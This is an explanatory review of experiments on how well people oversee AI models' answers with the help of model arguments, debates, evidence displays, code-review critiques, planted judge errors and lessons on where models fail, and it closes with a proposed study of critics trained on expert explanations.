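A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can outscore both the model and their own unaided work, without anyone judging the model's answers. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers on a four-choice test, and the model gets 60% right whether or not the person knows the answer. The person scores 55% by guessing on the rest and 76% by copying the model on the rest. But once the model correctly answers every question the person knows, this strategy is no better than copying every answer.

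The transcripts don't prove that people did this, since people may also talk longer about questions they find hard. On a second task, with questions about long stories that nobody had time to read in full, the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy. The researchers think this is probably because participants could rarely know the answers in advance, so the strategy would not have worked.

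### Twenty minutes of research

The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* used questions that few participants could answer unaided. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, participants went through these steps:

1. They estimated the probability that each answer was right.
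2. They read GPT-4's answer and its supporting argument, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half the participants also read six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check that particular answer.
3. They gave a new estimate.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

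GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants with the research questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.19). Neither group did better than it would have by copying GPT-4's answers every time. Those with the research questions did slightly, though significantly, worse in the first wave of 67 recruits, but not in the second wave of 39.

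After doing their own research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many reasoned that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. But some increase in confidence is reasonable. Suppose someone thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and that their research would expose 30% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If they find no problem, they should become 81% confident, even though the answer will sometimes be wrong. Becoming equally confident would be a mistake if the research had little chance of exposing an error. The experiment can't cleanly separate reasonable increases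 in confidence from mistaken ones, because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research.

The help was also mediocre. Specialists reviewed the research questions for the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong, and judged only 39% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the share was still only 55%. The experiment therefore tests how people use help of known and limited quality. It doesn't test critiques, because the research questions didn't say what was wrong with an answer. It also doesn't test training on expert explanations, because GPT-4 was a general-purpose model.

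### Arguments for both answers

An earlier experiment by the same team comes closer to testing critiques, because half of its 192 participants read a model's arguments for each of the two possible answers. All 192 then questioned the model, GPT-3.5, as much as they liked. The researchers gave each participant four questions, chosen so that GPT-3.5's own answer was right on exactly three.

Talking to the model raised accuracy from 55% to 71%, still below the model's own 75%. Participants who had read both arguments reached 73%, and the others reached 69%. The researchers found no significant overall benefit from reading the arguments, but participants who read them were more accurate on the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be replicated.

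The extended version of *Confirmation bias* examines 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In another 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. So people can catch a model's errors by questioning it, but participants didn't do so often enough to be more accurate than if they had copied its answers.

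The researchers also tried to use people's questioning to guide a model. They gave GPT-3.5 one of a participant's dialogues and told it to imitate that person's strategy on new questions. Some participants knew they would earn a £6 bonus if this raised the model's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Nobody earned it, though one person's dialogues raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%.

Debate worked better in a newer experiment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, each defending one of two statements. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). When a single model argued for one statement, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3%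 before, 48.8% after).

The design explains some of the contrast with the earlier experiment. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, so there was more to correct. Judges also couldn't do well by copying the model, since it argued for both sides. The final 57.6% is still modest. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too few to show clearly that the result is better than chance. The experiment tests whether people can use opposing arguments, and the debaters were not trained on expert explanations.

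### Help that works only when the model is right

Average accuracy can hide a decline in oversight. If people copy a model more often, they do better on the questions it gets right and worse on the ones it gets wrong. The questions it gets wrong are the ones that matter for oversight, because approving an answer that is already correct doesn't improve it.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, with help from a model that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. The researchers ran ten versions of the task, each with different people, and compared the versions on 280 sentences that the model was unsure about.

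Raters who saw the model's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the model was right, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when the model was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Showing only search results and quoted evidence worked better, raising accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right without lowering it when the model was wrong. Showing a single round of arguments for both verdicts neither helped nor harmed accuracy.

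After raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing the evidence no longer helped. The complete display, which included the model's verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate.

Two studies from 2026 tried similar help on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. They tested three candidate answers with reasons, and also a method in which the model split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage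 points:

| Help | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |
| Two answers with explanations (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3 (not significant) |
| Three answers with reasons (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Task split into parts (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

In the study by Shi and colleagues, overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with three answers and 64.5% with divided tasks. But people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. With three answers, their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Even when the list included the right answer alongside the wrong one the model preferred, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on one set of tasks and 16% on another,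 though they couldn't see which answer the model preferred.

Shi and colleagues treat these as observational comparisons, so something other than the help may explain part of the drop. The assistants also lacked the web search that the model had when it answered some of the questions alone, so their advice was sometimes worse than the model's own answer. All three studies test how people use explanations, but none gave people critiques from a model trained to find faults.

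### Critiques for code reviewers

A controlled experiment with programmers separates the accuracy of critiques from their effect on the reader. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) inserted 48 problems into 12 small programs, ranging from duplicated code to logic bugs. Twenty-nine developers then wrote 72 reviews, starting each one from scratch, from a review by ChatGPT, or from a review that correctly named every inserted problem. The researchers wrote this last kind themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers it was generated automatically.

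Developers who started from ChatGPT's code review kept 89% of the problems it reported. They reported a larger number of minor problems than developers who worked alone, but not a larger number of serious ones. They also concentrated on the lines that the review mentioned, while developers working alone commented on many different parts of the code. So even an accurate critique can make a reviewer less likely to notice other problems.

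The complete review had the same effect on where developers looked. It saved no time, because they still had to understand and check each comment, and it didn't make them more confident. The critiques in this condition were accurate by design, so any remaining problem lay in how people used them. The study doesn't test how training affects a critic, since ChatGPT had only a general instruction to review the code.

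People can also underuse critiques. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) reports that many reviewers found a tool's criticism of their drafts vague or generic and disregarded it. One said, "I do really check the AI feedback, but I just ignore it." Ignoring a generic comment may be sensible, so this is weak evidence of how people would treat a specific and correct one. The tool also criticised the reviewers' own writing rather than answers by another model.

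### Planted errors in EduPanel

Researchers who know which pieces of advice are wrong can measure directly how often people notice. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did this with an AI judge made up of three copies of Gemini 3 Flash with different roles. The judge scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, pacing and suitability for a particular student.

Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten qualities without help. They then saw the judge's score and reasons for each one, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could change their own score. The instructions warned that the judge could be wrong, but didn't mention that the researchers had changed some of its scores by at least two points. The researchers removed changes that nobody could check from the video alone, which left 26 planted errors.

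The experts gave planted errors an average agreement of 2.73, compared with 3.85 for scores that were close to the reference. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.77, which means that a randomly chosen rating of a planted error was lower than a randomly chosen rating of a score close to the reference about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that agreement ratings don't distinguish errors from correct scores, and 1 would mean that they always do.

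If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. The AUC of 0.77 is not the share of errors they caught. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off. At these rates, most objections would be mistaken if errors were rare. For example, if 50 of a judge's 1,000 scores were wrong, experts would object to 22 of the wrong scores and 95 of the right ones.

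Experts rarely changed their scores. They revised 21% of their ratings where there was a planted error and 17% where the judge was right. Dong and colleagues report that 17% of the revised ratings on planted errors moved towards the false score and away from the reference. Taken literally, that is about 11 of 312 ratings, which would mean few experts were misled. But their matching figure for helpful changes is a percentage of all the ratings. If the 17% is too, about 53 ratings moved the wrong way, which would be most of the revisions.

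The experts rarely revised their scores, which also limits what can be learned from the planted errors. They had committed to a score before they saw the judge's, which probably protected them from being swayed, whereas people in the other experiments usually saw the model's help before deciding. The planted errors were altered scores, and if the reasons beside them still supported the original scores, the mismatch would have made the errors easier to notice than mistakes backed by convincing reasons.

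On scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the judge's work. No group scored the videos twice without the judge, so some of the improvement could come from practice. In addition, a researcher who had read the judge's comments set the reference scores. The improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points when the reference scores were based only on the experts' unaided ratings.

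The judge did find at least one real fault that all 12 experts had missed. The narrator of a video about meiosis places the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. EduPanel offers some evidence that a judge's criticisms can be accurate, and better evidence on how people respond to bad ones. It does not test training on expert explanations, because the judge works from a written rubric.

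### Teaching people where a model fails

Researchers can teach people in advance which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, instead of giving them a critique of each answer. A team led by Hussein Mozannar tried this in 2023 by grouping a model's mistakes, having a language model describe each group, and teaching people the descriptions. The teaching didn't make people more accurate at answering exam questions with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

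They first checked whether there were any patterns worth teaching. A useful pattern should account for many of the model's mistakes and describe questions on which it fails often, so they measured two quantities:

coverage = the model's errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A group counted as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of its attempts wrong, which is an error ratio of at least 0.5. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, covering 37.6% of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2%. So error patterns exist, but a stronger model may have fewer of them, and learning them may prevent fewer mistakes.

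Finding the patterns automatically was harder. The researchers scored how closely generated descriptions matched the known groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (a perfect match). The 2023 method never scored above 3.25, while simply asking GPT-4o what the wrong answers had in common often scored close to 4. People in the original experiment may therefore have studied poor descriptions.

The earlier experiment may also have missed a benefit because of what it measured. Someone can learn that a model is bad at statistics but still copy its answer because they can't solve the problem themselves. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people to predict when they should avoid the model, before and after studying the 2023 descriptions. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large (effect size 0.88 standard deviations, p = 0.0009). These were the same imperfect descriptions, so poor wording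 can't fully explain why the earlier experiment found no benefit.

The participants saw the same 20 questions both times, and there was no untaught control group, so practice may explain some of the gain. The lessons also made participants worse at predicting failures on some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't fit.

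This study tests whether people can use general warnings about a model. A model, rather than experts, wrote the warnings. Expert explanations sorted by cause might supply better warnings, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### The comparison that nobody has made

None of these experiments tests whether a critic trained on expert explanations makes people better supervisors than an untrained critic does. OpenAI came closest by comparing the critiques themselves. In 2022 its contractors found a trained critic's critiques helpful more often than a general model's, and in 2024 raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. But when OpenAI measured how well people worked with a critic, it compared them with people who had no critic, so any benefit could have come simply from having a capable model's help.

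A direct test would use two copies of the same model, with only one trained on expert explanations. Reviewers would judge answers with critiques from one copy, the other, or neither, and say what was wrong with each answer. The answers could come from a collection such as *FindTheFlaws*, so that researchers could check both the critiques and the reviewers' reasons against an expert's account. Some critiques should be wrong, so that researchers can measure how often reviewers reject them.

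Such a trial could be large. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports an experiment at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, in which more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews of submitted papers received feedback from a language model. Reviewers were free to act on the feedback or ignore it. The feedback was on reviews written by people, but researchers could randomly assign critiques of a model's answers in the same way.
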